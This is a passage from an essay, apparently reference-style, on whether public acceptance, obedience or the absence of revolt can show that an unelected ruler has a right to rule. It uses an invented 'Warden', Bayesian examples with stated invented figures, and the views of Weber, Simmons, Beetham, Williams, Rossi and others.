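# Public acceptance and rightful authority in arguments about unelected rulers

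## What "legitimacy" means in sociology and in philosophy

As most philosophers use the term, a government has political legitimacy when it has a right to rule, not merely the power to. Sociologists, following the German scholar Max Weber (1864–1920), call a government legitimate when the people under it believe that it is entitled to command them. Unelected rulers, taken broadly, are any who make binding decisions for people who did not elect them, including kings, ruling parties and juntas but also judges and central bankers. Arguments about such rulers often shift from one meaning of legitimacy to the other, as when defenders point out that people obey, approve of or trust a ruler and conclude that the ruler has a right to rule. The same argument could be made for letting a computer system make binding decisions.

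### An invented ruler

Take an imaginary country whose head of government goes by the title of Warden. He has never stood for election. Nearly everyone obeys his laws and pays his taxes, 85% of adults tell pollsters that they approve of him, and the economy has done well for years. Someone who cites these facts in the Warden's favour could mean any of several things:

- People obey him.
- People approve of him.
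- People believe that he is entitled to rule.
- He came to power lawfully.
- He governs well.
- He has a right to rule.

The facts show that people obey the Warden and approve of him. They also lend some support to the claim that he governs well, though the growth might be due more to an oil field than to him. They don't show how he came to power, whether he has a right to it, or even whether his people think he does. A citizen can like the way he runs the country and still think he ought to have faced a vote, or detest everything he does and still regard him as the rightful heir. "Acceptance" is a useful loose term for any favourable attitude toward a ruler, from approval and trust to a belief in the ruler's entitlement to rule. "Acquiescence" is looser still, since it means only that people go along without resisting, for whatever reason.

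### Weber's concept: a belief among the ruled

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) began his account of legitimacy with power, the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. Almost any quality or circumstance can confer power. *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", is the narrower probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. A Bedouin chief who levies payments from caravans passing his stronghold has it over travellers who have only their route in common. Every true case involves a minimum of voluntary submission, meaning some interest in obeying, whether ulterior or sincere. Habit, affection, advantage and ideals can all supply that interest, but he judged that even together they were too unreliable a basis for a system of rule. Normally there is also "a further element, the belief in legitimacy".

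In the sociological sense, a ruler is legitimate to the extent that his subjects believe he is entitled to command and act on that belief. Experimenters who study this belief today usually call it "perceived legitimacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber valued the concept for what it could explain, since he held that faith in a social order produces more stable conduct than self-interest or routine does.

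Weber sorted belief in legitimacy into three types by its grounds. Under traditional authority, people believe in the sanctity of very old customs and owe obedience to the person custom puts in charge, whose power it also limits. Under legal authority, they believe in a body of rules and in the right of those who hold office under it to give orders. They obey the office, and only within its powers. Under charismatic authority, they follow one individual out of devotion to his holiness, heroism or example. The Warden's people might think him entitled to rule because his father and grandfather were Wardens, because a council appointed him under a published statute, or because he led them through a war. An 85% approval rating could accompany any of these beliefs or none of them. Weber did not expect to find the types unmixed in history.

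How belief in a ruler's legitimacy can fail depends on its grounds. Weber expected charismatic leaders who kept failing their followers to lose their authority over them. His example was the Chinese emperor, whose people took droughts and floods as signs that he lacked the necessary virtue. Repeated disasters could force him to do public penance or even give up the throne. A Warden whom people obey out of custom might stay in power through a drought that would bring down one whom they obey as a miracle worker.

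Weber deliberately kept moral judgement out of the concept. He wrote that charisma depends only on how followers actually regard the leader, whatever the ethical verdict on him. He therefore classed berserker warriors and shamans with the heroes and saviours of conventional history. He also included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while noting that Smith might have been a "very sophisticated type of deliberate swindler". This approach makes sense for explaining why an army marches or a sect holds together, since a fraud whom the members believe has the same hold over them as a saint. Weber said that legitimacy may be treated "sociologically" only as the probability that certain attitudes will exist and the matching conduct will follow. This treatment sets the moral question aside without answering it, though later critics have doubted that the separation is so clean.

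The belief in legitimacy that Weber studied is a belief about a right. He observed that no prophet has ever thought that his gift depended on the attitude of the masses, and charismatic leaders treat people who ignore them as failing in a duty. A follower who accepts this thinks that the leader has the right to command and that she would do wrong to refuse. She does not infer that right from the number of people who believe in him. A sociologist records her belief, but whether it is correct is a question for moral philosophy.

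### The philosophers' concept: a right to rule

Philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule itself, for which "rightful authority" is a less ambiguous name. Weber's concept is descriptive and theirs is normative. To call the Warden legitimate in their sense is to judge that his rule meets some standard of justification. In *Originalism and Legitimacy*, Soames (2020) drew the distinction by whether the speaker endorses the legal system, since reporting other people's attitudes to it does not require endorsing it, but calling it morally legitimate does.

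De facto authority lies between bare power and rightful authority. A de facto authority claims the right to rule and to create obligations, and enough people go along with the claim to make it effective. A gang that only threatens people does not make this claim. The Warden makes it with every law he signs, and nearly everyone complies, so he is plainly a de facto authority. He is a rightful authority only if he actually has the right he claims.

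Thomas Hobbes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him, did not distinguish effective authority from legitimate authority. In his view, any sovereign who protects his subjects is legitimate, even if they promised obedience under threat. John Locke held that authority comes from the consent of the governed and lapses when a ruler oversteps natural law, so a ruler can keep control after losing his right to it. Immanuel Kant also recognised the distinction, but held that subjects must keep obeying a ruler who has forfeited his legitimacy by making laws to which not everyone could have consented.

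Kant's position separates legitimacy from political obligation, which is a moral duty to obey because the ruler commands and not only from fear of punishment. Most writers have assumed that the two go together. Whether they do depends on what a right to rule consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority distinguishes three possibilities. Suppose the Warden sends a shopkeeper a tax bill. He may have a justification for sending it and making her pay, which means only that he does no wrong in collecting. He may have a moral power to impose duties, in which case the bill gives her a duty to pay that she didn't have before. Or he may have a claim-right, so that her refusal wrongs him much as a defaulting borrower wrongs a lender. Showing that the Warden's tax collectors do more good than harm supports the justification, but establishing the power or the claim-right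 requires a further argument.

Contemporary philosophers disagree about how much of this is part of legitimacy. Joseph Raz holds that a legitimate authority creates duties to obey. William Edmundson thinks such an authority is justified in issuing directives, but that no duty to obey follows, even a provisional one, unless further conditions hold. Allen Buchanan similarly defines legitimacy as being morally justified in wielding political power, and reserves "authority" for governments that also meet conditions on obligation. Arthur Applbaum grants that legitimate rulers have the moral power to impose duties, but points out that the counterpart of a power is a liability. The shopkeeper is open to having a duty imposed on her, which is not the same as already being under a general duty to do as she is told.

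Robert Paul Wolff's anarchist argument goes much further. He maintains that no autonomous person can have a duty to obey a state whatever it commands, and so no state is legitimate. If he is right, the Warden's lack of a mandate makes no difference, because elected governments are illegitimate too. A. John Simmons resists that conclusion by separating a state's justification from its authority. A state can be justified because having one is morally better than having none, but it gains authority over a particular person only through that person's actual consent. Showing that the Warden's country is far better off with a government than without one would therefore not show that this government has authority over the shopkeeper. These writers disagree about much else, but none of them derives a duty to obey from the number of people who believe they have one.

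Rightful authority also differs from good or just government on most accounts. John Rawls treated legitimacy as a weaker standard than justice, so institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Philip Pettit separates the two further, calling a state just if the social order it imposes promotes every citizen's freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. The Warden could have the fairest courts and tax code in the region and still fail Pettit's test of legitimacy. Jean Hampton and Buchanan define legitimacy as a minimal kind of justice, so on their view the quality of his government would count directly towards his right to rule.

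### Legal legitimacy

Lawyers also use the word in a third sense. Fallon (2005), in *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, distinguished legal, sociological and moral criteria for legitimacy used in constitutional argument. He was writing about the United States, where unelected judges have the last word on much constitutional law. His sociological legitimacy is essentially Weber's concept, and his moral legitimacy is the philosophers'. Legal legitimacy means holding and using power according to the rules in force. A judge has it if the right body appointed her by the right procedure and she stays within her jurisdiction, whether or not anyone admires her or the rules are good.

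In *Author's Response*, a reply to commentators, Fallon (2020) offered the Nazi regime as an example of how the two senses can differ. The regime may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in 1930s Germany, but it had no moral legitimacy. This example shows that widespread belief in a ruler's right to rule does not guarantee that right, though it does not show that such belief is never evidence of it.

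Legal legitimacy is more closely tied to acceptance. A constitution determines whether an official holds office lawfully, but there may be no higher rule that determines whether the constitution itself is lawful. Fallon argued that the legal legitimacy of the US Constitution depends more on its acceptance today than on its ratification, whose legality is open to question. He drew on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that a legal system rests on a shared practice among officials, above all judges, of recognising certain things as law. The British Parliament's enactments ceased to be law in the thirteen colonies when Americans stopped accepting them after declaring independence.

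If the Warden seized power in breach of an old constitution, but judges and civil servants have since come to treat his decrees as law, his rule may now be legal. The acceptance that matters here is chiefly that of officials, which an opinion poll of the general public does not measure. Officials' acceptance also does not settle whether his rule is morally legitimate. Fallon thought the US Constitution only "minimally" legitimate in the moral sense, because it is imperfect and has never had unanimous consent.

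Legal and sociological legitimacy can also conflict. *The Supreme Court's Legitimacy Dilemma* (Grove 2019) describes judges who feel pressure to bend their reading of the law to protect their court's public reputation. Fallon discusses the example of *Ex parte Quirin* (1942). Nazi saboteurs had landed in the United States, and the government wanted to try them before military commissions and execute them quickly. At least one was an American citizen with a plausible claim to an ordinary trial. President Roosevelt had apparently let the justices know that he would defy a ruling in the prisoners' favour. The Court ruled against the prisoners almost immediately after oral argument and published its reasons later, which Fallon finds unpersuasive. If the citizen did have a right to an ordinary trial, as Fallon assumes for the sake of argument, the Court may have preserved its public standing by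 deciding the case incorrectly.

### What could make authority rightful

Four of the grounds philosophers offer for a right to rule matter most for unelected rulers. On the consent view, which descends from Locke, a ruler has authority over those who have agreed to it. On Raz's service view, a ruler has authority over people if they act better on the reasons they already have by following his directives than by relying on their own judgement. On the public justification view, associated with Rawls, political power is legitimate when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. On the equal say view, developed by Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny among others, only democratic decision-making treats people as equals and avoids subordinating some of them to others.

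The Warden's 85% does not satisfy any of these grounds as it stands. Approving of someone is not the same as agreeing to be ruled by him, and a popular ruler may still give bad directions. Even public justification, which sounds most like a matter of opinion, does not depend on what people actually think. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005) explains that Rawls's test addresses citizens conceived as free and equal, not citizens as they are. Each ground comes up again below with the relevant evidence, such as the record of obedience for consent and records of performance for service.

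## Can belief in a ruler's right create that right?

The Warden's supporters could make a shorter argument than any of those four, that if his people believe he is entitled to rule them, he is. Few philosophers defend the claim in this simple form, but anyone who treats the sociologists' definition of legitimacy as a moral standard reaches the same conclusion.

### Belief as the whole of legitimacy

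Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argued against this view in detail. He called the accounts he opposed "attitudinal" because they identify a state's legitimacy with its subjects' beliefs about it or feelings toward it. One example was the philosopher Charles Taylor's account, which counts a society as legitimate when its members value it enough to take on the burdens of belonging to it. Simmons used "legitimacy" to mean a state's moral right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them carry out those duties, and to use force if they don't. He denied that attitudes alone could give a state this right.

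The most familiar objection to attitudinal accounts is that they are circular. Suppose "the Warden is legitimate" just means "people believe that the Warden is legitimate". If we apply the definition again to what they believe, we get "people believe that people believe that the Warden is legitimate", and so on without end. Simmons thought this easy to repair, and noted that Weber sometimes made the repair himself. Sociologists can get a usable concept by describing the belief without the word "legitimate". They can ask, for example, whether the Warden's people regard his orders as binding, or his government as lawful or morally acceptable.

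Simmons next objected that attitudinal accounts mistake what judgements of legitimacy are about. He compared them with subjectivist theories in ethics, which hold that a person who calls an act wrong is only reporting her own negative feelings about it. Someone who calls the Warden legitimate seems to be saying that he has certain rights over others, but on an attitudinal account she is only describing his subjects' state of mind. Simmons allowed that those attitudes might be part of the argument for a state's legitimacy, but he denied that legitimacy could consist in them.

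The charge that it is odd to trace a ruler's right to his subjects is weaker than it looks. Song's *Legitimacy as Affirmation* defends an attitudinal account by pointing out that consent theories also base the state's right on a fact about its subjects, namely that they consented. Many ordinary facts have this structure. A banknote has purchasing power because people will accept it, yet that power is a fact about the banknote. It is harder to show that an attitude, as opposed to a free and informed act of agreement, can give anybody a right.

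Simmons's last charge is that subjects' loyalty is not enough to give a state the right to rule. The political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset had defined legitimacy as a system's capacity to create and sustain the belief that its institutions are the most appropriate ones for the society. This definition describes the state rather than its subjects, so it avoids the earlier complaint about describing the wrong thing, but Simmons thought it had a much deeper problem. A legitimate state has rights to impose duties and enforce them. If loyalty were enough to give it those rights, then whatever produced the loyalty would also produce the rights, even if it was indoctrination or the subjects' own stupidity or misperceptions. A Warden who spent ten years teaching every child that his family has a sacred title to the country would therefore acquire the title once enough of the children believed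 him. Simmons took this to be absurd. He added that the history of oppression shows how often people come to believe in the rights of those who merely hold irresistible power over them.

Conversely, he thinks a state can keep its right to rule when it loses support, provided that the fault lies with its subjects, who may be deceived, weak-willed or overwhelmed by a war. It would be natural to call such a state legitimate but unpopular.

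The indoctrination charge works only against people who hold that belief confers the right. Weber did not hold that, and Simmons accepted that social scientists have good reason to study what makes people comply. Hanna Pitkin had gone further in *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972), complaining that Weber's definition left no way to make sense of a person who judges a regime by rational standards independent of opinion. Simmons reported the complaint in a footnote and doubted that it would persuade the theorists it was aimed at. Theorists who adopt Weberian accounts typically think that no such standards exist, so Pitkin has only pointed out a consequence they already accept.

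An objection that doesn't presuppose objective standards might work better against them. Suppose 85% of the Warden's people believe he has a right to rule and the other 15% deny it, knowing they are outnumbered. If his right consisted in majority belief, the dissenters would be making a simple factual mistake, which they plainly are not. A sociologist who only records beliefs doesn't have to say they are making that mistake, but anyone who uses Weber's definition to judge whether the Warden has a right to rule does.

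### Rule that subjects' beliefs can justify

Several writers have argued that subjects' beliefs matter to a ruler's legitimacy but do not settle it. David Beetham, a British political theorist, asked whether a ruler's power measures up to his subjects' beliefs, rather than whether they believe he is legitimate. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he wrote that a power relationship is legitimate because it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

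Weber's and Beetham's accounts can differ when people are mistaken about the facts. Suppose the Warden's people think a Warden must have the votes of the council, but this one forged them. Nobody has found out, and 85% believe he is entitled to his office. Weber's sociologist would record a high level of belief in legitimacy. Beetham can say the Warden already lacks legitimacy, because he fails to meet his own people's standard.

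Beetham set three tests. First, rulers must acquire and exercise power under the established rules. He called power that breaks those rules illegitimate. Second, the rules must be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, for instance about where authority comes from and what government is for. Rules that have lost this support have a legitimacy deficit. Third, the ruled must show their consent by actions, such as swearing an oath or taking part in an election. When they publicly withdraw that consent, they delegitimate the ruler. A forged vote fails the first test. If the Warden inherited the office under an old statute in a country that no longer believes in inheritance, he passes the first test but fails the second. Ingold and Paul (2014), in *Multiple Legitimitäten*, drew on Beetham for their own three-dimensional concept because they found Weber's typology too incomplete and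 incoherent to explain structural political change.

None of this lets Beetham criticise the shared beliefs themselves. If rulers and ruled agree that one family is by nature fit to command and the others to serve, the family's rule can pass every test, even if the family has spent generations teaching everyone to think so. Beliefs may also not be shared widely enough to decide the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby's point that oppressed minorities often see political institutions as illegitimate because they rightly perceive the social order as unjust. Beetham was writing for social scientists who want to assess power within its own historical setting, and they may accept being unable to criticise shared beliefs. But it means that a ruler could meet all three tests without having rightful authority.

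### Agreement that keeps the peace

In *Legitimacy without Liberalism* (2017), Amanda Greene keeps Weber's standard nearly unchanged and argues that subjects' belief in a state's right to rule matters morally. In her view, this belief indicates that the state owes its stability to "civic alignment", a fit between how rulers govern and what their subjects value. A state that is stable for this reason can secure the goods of peaceful cooperation with very little violence or intimidation.

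Two countries could both be quiet, one with the Warden's policemen on every corner and the other with people who pay their taxes because they think the demand is proper. Greene is surely right that the second is morally better off, and an observer can see this without first deciding whether either regime is just, liberal or democratic. Rossi (2024), a critic of Greene's position, adds two points in its favour in *Critical Responsiveness*. It respects the common view that citizens' actual opinions of their government should count for something, and it brings a modern state about as close to a voluntary association as such a state can get. For Greene, another advantage is that researchers can measure belief in legitimacy without taking sides on contested values.

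Greene's argument does not establish the right that Simmons had in mind. Widespread agreement gives everyone in the country, including a shopkeeper who rejects the Warden, a reason not to wreck the peace. It doesn't follow that the shopkeeper owes him obedience, or that she wrongs him by evading a tax when her evasion threatens nobody's safety. On Simmons's division, peace helps show that having the state is good, but it does not prove that the state has authority over her. Greene can fairly answer that she is offering a standard for evaluating states, not a theory of the duty to obey. But then a defender of the Warden cannot use her argument to establish that duty.

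The other difficulty is indoctrination. Greene and Ilaria Cozzaglio, in joint work that Rossi discusses, accept that support keeps much of its moral weight even when the government itself generated it, but they set two conditions. Rulers must use coercion in ways that fit both their community's values and the kind of authority they claim, and their subjects must perceive the fit. A Warden who claims authority from ancient custom and then sends soldiers to break up a customary festival fails these conditions, however popular he is. But if he first persuades the next generation that the festival is shameful, he can ban it and meet both conditions. A thoroughly indoctrinated population could be among the most peaceful anywhere, so public order does not rule out tyranny.

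### Acceptance that power produces

The British philosopher Bernard Williams tried to exclude cases of this sort while still locating legitimacy in politics as people actually live it. Hall defends his political essays, published posthumously in 2005, in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015). According to Hall, Williams began with what he called the first political question, which is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because people must answer it before they can take up any other political question. Unlike Hobbes, Williams did not think that answering it was enough for legitimacy, since the purpose of politics is to save people from terror and states can inflict terror too.

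Rulers therefore have to be able to explain how their power differs from the problem it is supposed to solve, and showing that they dominate successfully is not enough. Williams called this requirement the basic legitimation demand. It arises when one person coerces another and also claims that the other would be wrong to fight back. The Warden, unlike a mere gang, claims this, so he owes the shopkeeper a justification that makes sense to her in her historical circumstances. Telling her that without taxes there would be no courts at least has the form of a justification, unlike threatening her with prison if she doesn't pay.

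Williams's example of a group to whom rulers offered nothing was the helots, a subject population whom the Spartans openly treated as enemies. The Spartans could give them no reason not to revolt, so the two groups had no political relationship. He thought that non-liberal states had met the demand in other periods, but that under modern conditions only a liberal answer would make sense to people.

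A standard that depends on what makes sense to subjects is open to the indoctrination charge, because rulers can influence what makes sense to them. Williams therefore added a critical theory principle, which holds that if disadvantaged people accept a justification only because of the power it is meant to justify, their acceptance does not make that power legitimate.

Critics have asked whether Williams's argument relies on moral premises, which he wanted to avoid as a starting point. Matt Sleat argued that the requirement to justify power to every subject presupposes that every person matters. Hall replies that the requirement comes from the ruler's own claim. By demanding allegiance from the shopkeeper, the Warden takes on the burden of justifying himself to her, which he would not have toward a group he treated simply as enemies. This reply keeps Williams consistent, but it apparently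 lets a ruler escape the demand by ceasing to claim authority over the people he mistreats. He would then be their conqueror, though, and could not call them disobedient. Glen Newey objected instead that people in politics constantly dispute whether justifications succeed and rarely settle the dispute, so a successful justification can hardly be what distinguishes politics from force.

The critical theory principle is the part of Williams's theory most open to objection. Rossi reports three defences of it that Cozzaglio and Greene set out. Williams might say that rulers do wrong when they shape their subjects' values, but this is the kind of moral premise he wanted to avoid. He might say that political rule as such is incompatible with acceptance that rulers produce themselves, but this assumes his own view of politics against Weber's. Or he might say that a government which produces its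 own acceptance has not solved the first political question, but this looks hard to show, since such a government can keep excellent order. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, also finds the principle in tension with Williams's aim of drawing political standards from political life. These difficulties are part of a wider worry, which Sleat tries to answer in *Between Moralism and Realpolitik*, that theories like Williams's turn back into moral philosophy if they include moral conditions and approve of any successful power if they don't.

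Rossi takes the third way, and supports the principle with a claim about knowledge. People need a reasonably accurate picture of their society to tell whether a government has brought order or merely a disguised war that one side has won. Rulers who shape that picture to suit themselves deprive people of it. Rossi therefore objects that acceptance produced by the rulers themselves is unreliable, whatever anyone thinks about freedom or fairness. He compares it with a journal editor who knowingly sends a paper to its own author for review. The author might be the best critic available, but the editor would be reckless to rely on the report. A child's belief that father knows best is unreliable for the same reason if the father instilled it.

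From this, Rossi develops a way to filter the beliefs that social scientists measure. Researchers first find out how far people believe in the ruler's right and what story supports the belief. They then trace how the story spread. If that is hard to trace, they can compare the story with the best available social science, since a mismatch suggests that something went wrong earlier. Rossi's example is apartheid South Africa, whose official stories about ethnic origins were discredited by historical and ethnographic research. If the people in power produced the belief that supports them, researchers should set it aside. Rossi adds that a belief with a bad origin may still be true, so debunking it gives people some reason to withdraw their support but does not prove that the institution is bad.

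Every society passes on beliefs about itself, and elected governments run schools too, so the filter could exclude nearly every belief. Rossi answers that suspicion should rise with inequality of power. Stories about family values deserve more suspicion in a strongly patriarchal society, as do stories about private property in a capitalist one. He accepts that this would call many states and families into question, and regards that as a merit.

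The bigger problem is with beliefs that pass the test, because removing one source of error from a belief does not make it true. Rossi suggests, as a question for further research, that people who live under a government are best placed to judge it because they know what its power does to them. This has some force when a shopkeeper judges how the Warden treats her, but much less when she and most of her neighbours conclude that he may also rule the neighbour who disagrees.

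### One approval rating under a free press and under censorship

Imagine two copies of the Warden's country. In both, 85% of adults approve of him and the same 85% say he is entitled to rule. Assume they answer pollsters honestly, though people living under censorship may well not. In both countries, the Warden gave his brother the oil concession for free. In the open country, newspapers have reported this for years and his opponents bring it up constantly. In the closed country, a ministry vets every publication, schoolbooks credit the Warden's family with the nation's survival, and hardly anyone knows who owns the oil.

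A sociologist who follows Weber would record the same belief in legitimacy in both countries, and she would be right to if her aim is to predict whether people will pay their taxes next year. Beetham's tests can distinguish the two countries only if people in the closed one think that a Warden must not enrich his family. His rule then fails by their own standard, although they don't know it. If the schoolbooks have also taught them that the oil is the family's property, he passes. Greene would find both countries peaceful, but she could still rate the closed one lower because threats keep its editors quiet, and she is looking for stability with little intimidation.

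Rossi's filter removes most of the closed country's 85%, because the Warden's ministry controls both the story of his family and the facts that would count against it. It removes less of the open country's 85%, because people there have heard the worst about the oil and still think the Warden is entitled to rule. Even with a free press, though, part of their belief may still come from him if his friends own the newspapers or the same schoolbooks are in use.

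Individual cases are less clear than the totals. A villager in the closed country might support the Warden because he piped clean water to her street. She can see the water, so the censors did not produce that reason. But they have kept from her how much more the oil money could have paid for, and her overall judgement depends on that too. Anyone applying the filter would need to know people's reasons, which a simple approval question does not reveal.

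Williams's principle and a concern for reliability can also give different results. Suppose a private media owner with no ties to the Warden had buried the oil story to please an advertiser. As worded, the principle would not apply, since the Warden's own power did not produce the acceptance. But the people would be just as ignorant, and their approval would be just as poor a guide to whether the Warden deserves it.

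A small calculation shows how much the poll is worth as evidence in each country. Take the hypothesis that the Warden meets some condition for rightful authority, for instance that people do better on the reasons they already have by following his directives. Bayes' rule says that the odds on a hypothesis after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(85% approval if he meets the condition) ÷ P(85% approval if he does not)

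The following numbers are invented for illustration. In the open country, the chance of at least 85% approval is 0.60 if the ruler meets the condition and 0.10 if he doesn't. Such approval is six times as likely if he meets it, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability that he does at about 86%. In the closed country, censorship makes high approval likely either way, with chances of 0.90 and 0.75. The ratio is only 1.2, and the probability rises to about 55%. Approval below 85% would be more informative there than high approval. Its chance is 0.10 if he meets the condition and 0.25 if he doesn't, so it would lower the probability from 50% to about 29%.

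The closed country's poll is therefore weak evidence for the Warden, but it isn't evidence against him. He may rule well despite the censorship. To show that he does, his defenders would need evidence that his ministry does not control, such as infant mortality figures that outsiders have checked.

### Acceptance as a sign, a condition or a cause

Public acceptance can matter to a ruler's right to rule in three ways, each of which needs a different kind of proof. It may be a sign that he meets some other condition for that right, it may itself be a condition, or it may bring about something valuable, such as peace, that counts in his favour.

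The calculation above treated acceptance as a sign that a ruler meets some condition. A defender who takes this approach has to name the condition and argue that meeting it gives a ruler the right to rule. He also has to show that the people who accept the ruler can tell whether the ruler meets it, and would probably have rejected him if he did not. Showing this is easier for some conditions than for others. People usually know whether their local magistrate takes bribes. They are much less likely to know whether the economy grew because of the Warden's policies or because of the oil, and they may all be unaware that a council vote was forged.

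If most of an informed public rejects a ruler, that is also a reason to suspect a problem with the ruler's claim, even on a theory in which public opinion confers no authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pitkin read Locke as treating the absence of consent only as a sign of illegitimacy, so that consent itself was not strictly necessary. Simmons thinks she misread Locke, but the idea does not depend on Locke. When acceptance is only a sign that a ruler meets some other condition for authority, better evidence about that condition can replace it altogether.

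Song treats acceptance as both a condition of the right to rule and its source. By acceptance he means an attitude he calls affirmation, which is support for a state's system of government out of a conviction that the system is right and proper. The idea builds on the political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific support, which people give to officials and policies that suit them, and diffuse support, which they give to the underlying political system. Song then argues that ruling is part of what a state is, so whoever affirms a state affirms its rule and cannot consistently resist it. This is meant to explain why cheering for a football team gives the team no authority over its fans, since teams, unlike states, do not rule anyone.

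Song answers the indoctrination charge by arguing that affirmation, like consent, binds only under proper conditions. Consent obtained by fraud or threats binds nobody, and neither does affirmation obtained by trickery, deceit or manipulation. This answers the example of the closed country's schoolbooks, but Song then needs a way to tell manipulated affirmation from free affirmation, so he also faces the problem of the filter.

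The step from affirming to granting is harder to accept. A woman's belief that her neighbour owns a field doesn't give him the field, and believing that the Warden has a right to rule may likewise not give him that right. A believer who dodged the Warden's taxes would be inconsistent, but people can be inconsistent without violating anyone's rights. Song also allows that people can withdraw their affirmation at any time, which ends their obligation. The Warden would then lose his authority over exactly those people who no longer think he has it.

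So a defender who treats acceptance as a condition must show that an attitude can transfer a right, that people hold this attitude toward the system and not just the ruler, that they came to it freely, and that everyone over whom the ruler claims the right holds it. An 85% approval rating measures something closer to specific support. Even if 85% affirmed the system, the other 15% of the country would remain outside the ruler's authority, just as they would under partial consent on Simmons's view.

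Greene's argument treats acceptance as a cause of other goods, so a defender's main task is to show that acceptance produces them. In the Warden's country, peace might depend on his police, or on oil revenue that lets him employ a fifth of the workforce, and approval might be a by-product. The defender would also need to compare alternatives, because the country might be just as peaceful under a ruler whom people could vote out. Suppose the defender succeeds on both counts, and removing the Warden would start a civil war. The Warden's subjects would then have a strong reason to leave him in office. They would have the same reason if he had stolen the office, so that reason alone cannot show that he has a right to it.

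## Obedience and the absence of revolt

Defenders of unelected rulers often have better records of conduct than of opinion. Nearly everyone in the Warden's country pays his taxes and obeys his laws, and in all his years in office nobody has tried to overthrow him. A defender could argue from this record as follows:

1. The Warden's people obey him and do not rebel.
2. So they accept his rule.
3. So he has a right to rule them.

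Each "so" marks a separate inference. The first infers people's attitudes from their behaviour, which is a problem for social scientists, and the second derives a right from those attitudes, which is a problem for moral philosophers. The word "accept" makes the two look closer than they are. Obedience shows at most that people put up with the Warden, and that gives him no rights, just as handing over a wallet gives a mugger no right to it. For the second inference to work, "accept" has to mean something more like "agree to".

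### From obedience to belief

The quickest way to avoid arguing from obedience to belief is to define legitimacy as obedience. In *To Craft Democracies*, a book on how countries become democratic, Di Palma (1990) used "legitimacy" and "loyalty" simply to mean compliance, and asked whether legitimacy needs to be anything more. On that usage the Warden is legitimate as soon as people obey him. But calling him legitimate then implies nothing about what they believe, so it doesn't help a defender argue that he has a right to rule.

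Weber denied that every case of submission to the powerful comes from a belief in their legitimacy, or even involves one. Individuals and whole groups may fake loyalty because it is to their advantage, or comply out of material self-interest. They may also submit from "individual weakness and helplessness because there is no acceptable alternative". He counted conduct as obedience when people act as though the command were reason enough, whatever they think of its content. When the shopkeeper's cheque arrives on time, a tax inspector can't tell whether she thinks the Warden is entitled to the money, fears a fine, hopes to keep a government contract, or has never thought about it.

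Weber offers the Warden's defender one good reply. If he was right that other motives are too unreliable to sustain a system of rule, a ruler who has lasted for decades probably has some believers. The reply does not establish who they are, though. Weber also described rulers who can drop even the pretence of legitimacy, because their subjects are helpless and their guards share their interests. His examples included the Praetorians, the Roman emperors' bodyguard. Even then, he thought, it matters a lot on what grounds the staff regard the chief as legitimate. The Warden's long survival might therefore be evidence that his police believe in him without being evidence that the shopkeeper does.

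### What obedience is worth as evidence

A calculation with invented figures shows how little ordinary compliance can reveal. Start with even odds on whether a given taxpayer believes in the Warden's right to rule or rejects it and merely fears his inspectors. Suppose that 95% of believers pay their taxes, and that 90% of frightened non-believers do too. If she pays, Bayes' rule gives

P(believer, given that she pays) = (0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

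Her payment raises the probability that she is a believer from 50% to about 51%. Non-payment would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 33%, because only 5% of believers and 10% of non-believers risk it.

Now suppose that the Warden abolishes inspections and fines, and everyone knows it. Among those who have been paying, 70% of believers carry on, but only 10% of the people who paid from fear do. If the taxpayer still pays, the probability that she is a believer becomes

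(0.51 × 0.70) ÷ (0.51 × 0.70 + 0.49 × 0.10) ≈ 0.88

The same act is far better evidence once the threat has gone, because believers and non-believers now behave differently. It is still not conclusive, since some non-believers might keep paying because they value the schools or expect the inspectors to return. If 40% of non-believers did so, the probability would be about 65%.

National figures have the same weakness. With enforcement in place, 90% of people pay if nobody believes and 95% pay if everybody does. Compliance of 92.5% therefore implies that half the population believes, but only if the 90% is exactly right. If fear alone makes 92% of people pay, the same compliance implies that only about 17% believe. Inferring belief from compliance requires knowing very precisely how many people would pay without believing.

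### Why people who reject a ruler may not revolt

People who hate a government have a reason to overthrow it but may still not revolt, because a revolt needs many people to act together and each has to guess what the others will do. The absence of revolt is therefore weaker evidence of public acceptance than it looks. The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a usurper can rule a population a hundred times larger than his own party by preventing his enemies from learning how many they are. Even the men who carry out his orders may wish for his fall, but they obey because they do not know one another's intentions, which Hume thought was the sole cause of the usurper's security. People worsen this ignorance when they hide their real opinions in public, which social scientists call preference falsification.

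In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* (final version 1986), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a modern dictatorship's survival depends on whether people have an alternative that they prefer and can actually choose, not on whether they think the regime legitimate. An isolated person who despises the Warden has no such alternative until somebody organises one. Loss of legitimacy is therefore not enough to bring a regime down. Liberalisation, in his view, requires an open break within the ruling bloc, the people and institutions whose support the regime depends on.

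Przeworski explained such breaks by considering one member of the bloc who is deciding whether to join a move against the regime. The move succeeds if at least *k* members take part. If she joins, she shares in the victory if at least *k* − 1 others join too, but can expect something very unpleasant if fewer do. If she stays out, she keeps her place on the side of power if the move fails, but ends up among the losers if it succeeds. Her decision therefore depends heavily on what she expects the others to do.

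A simplified version with numbers makes the dependence clearer. Let *p* be the probability that enough others join. Say that joining a successful move is worth 10 to her, joining a failed one −40, staying with a surviving regime 10, and staying with a defeated one 0. Joining is the better bet when

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 10(1 − *p*)

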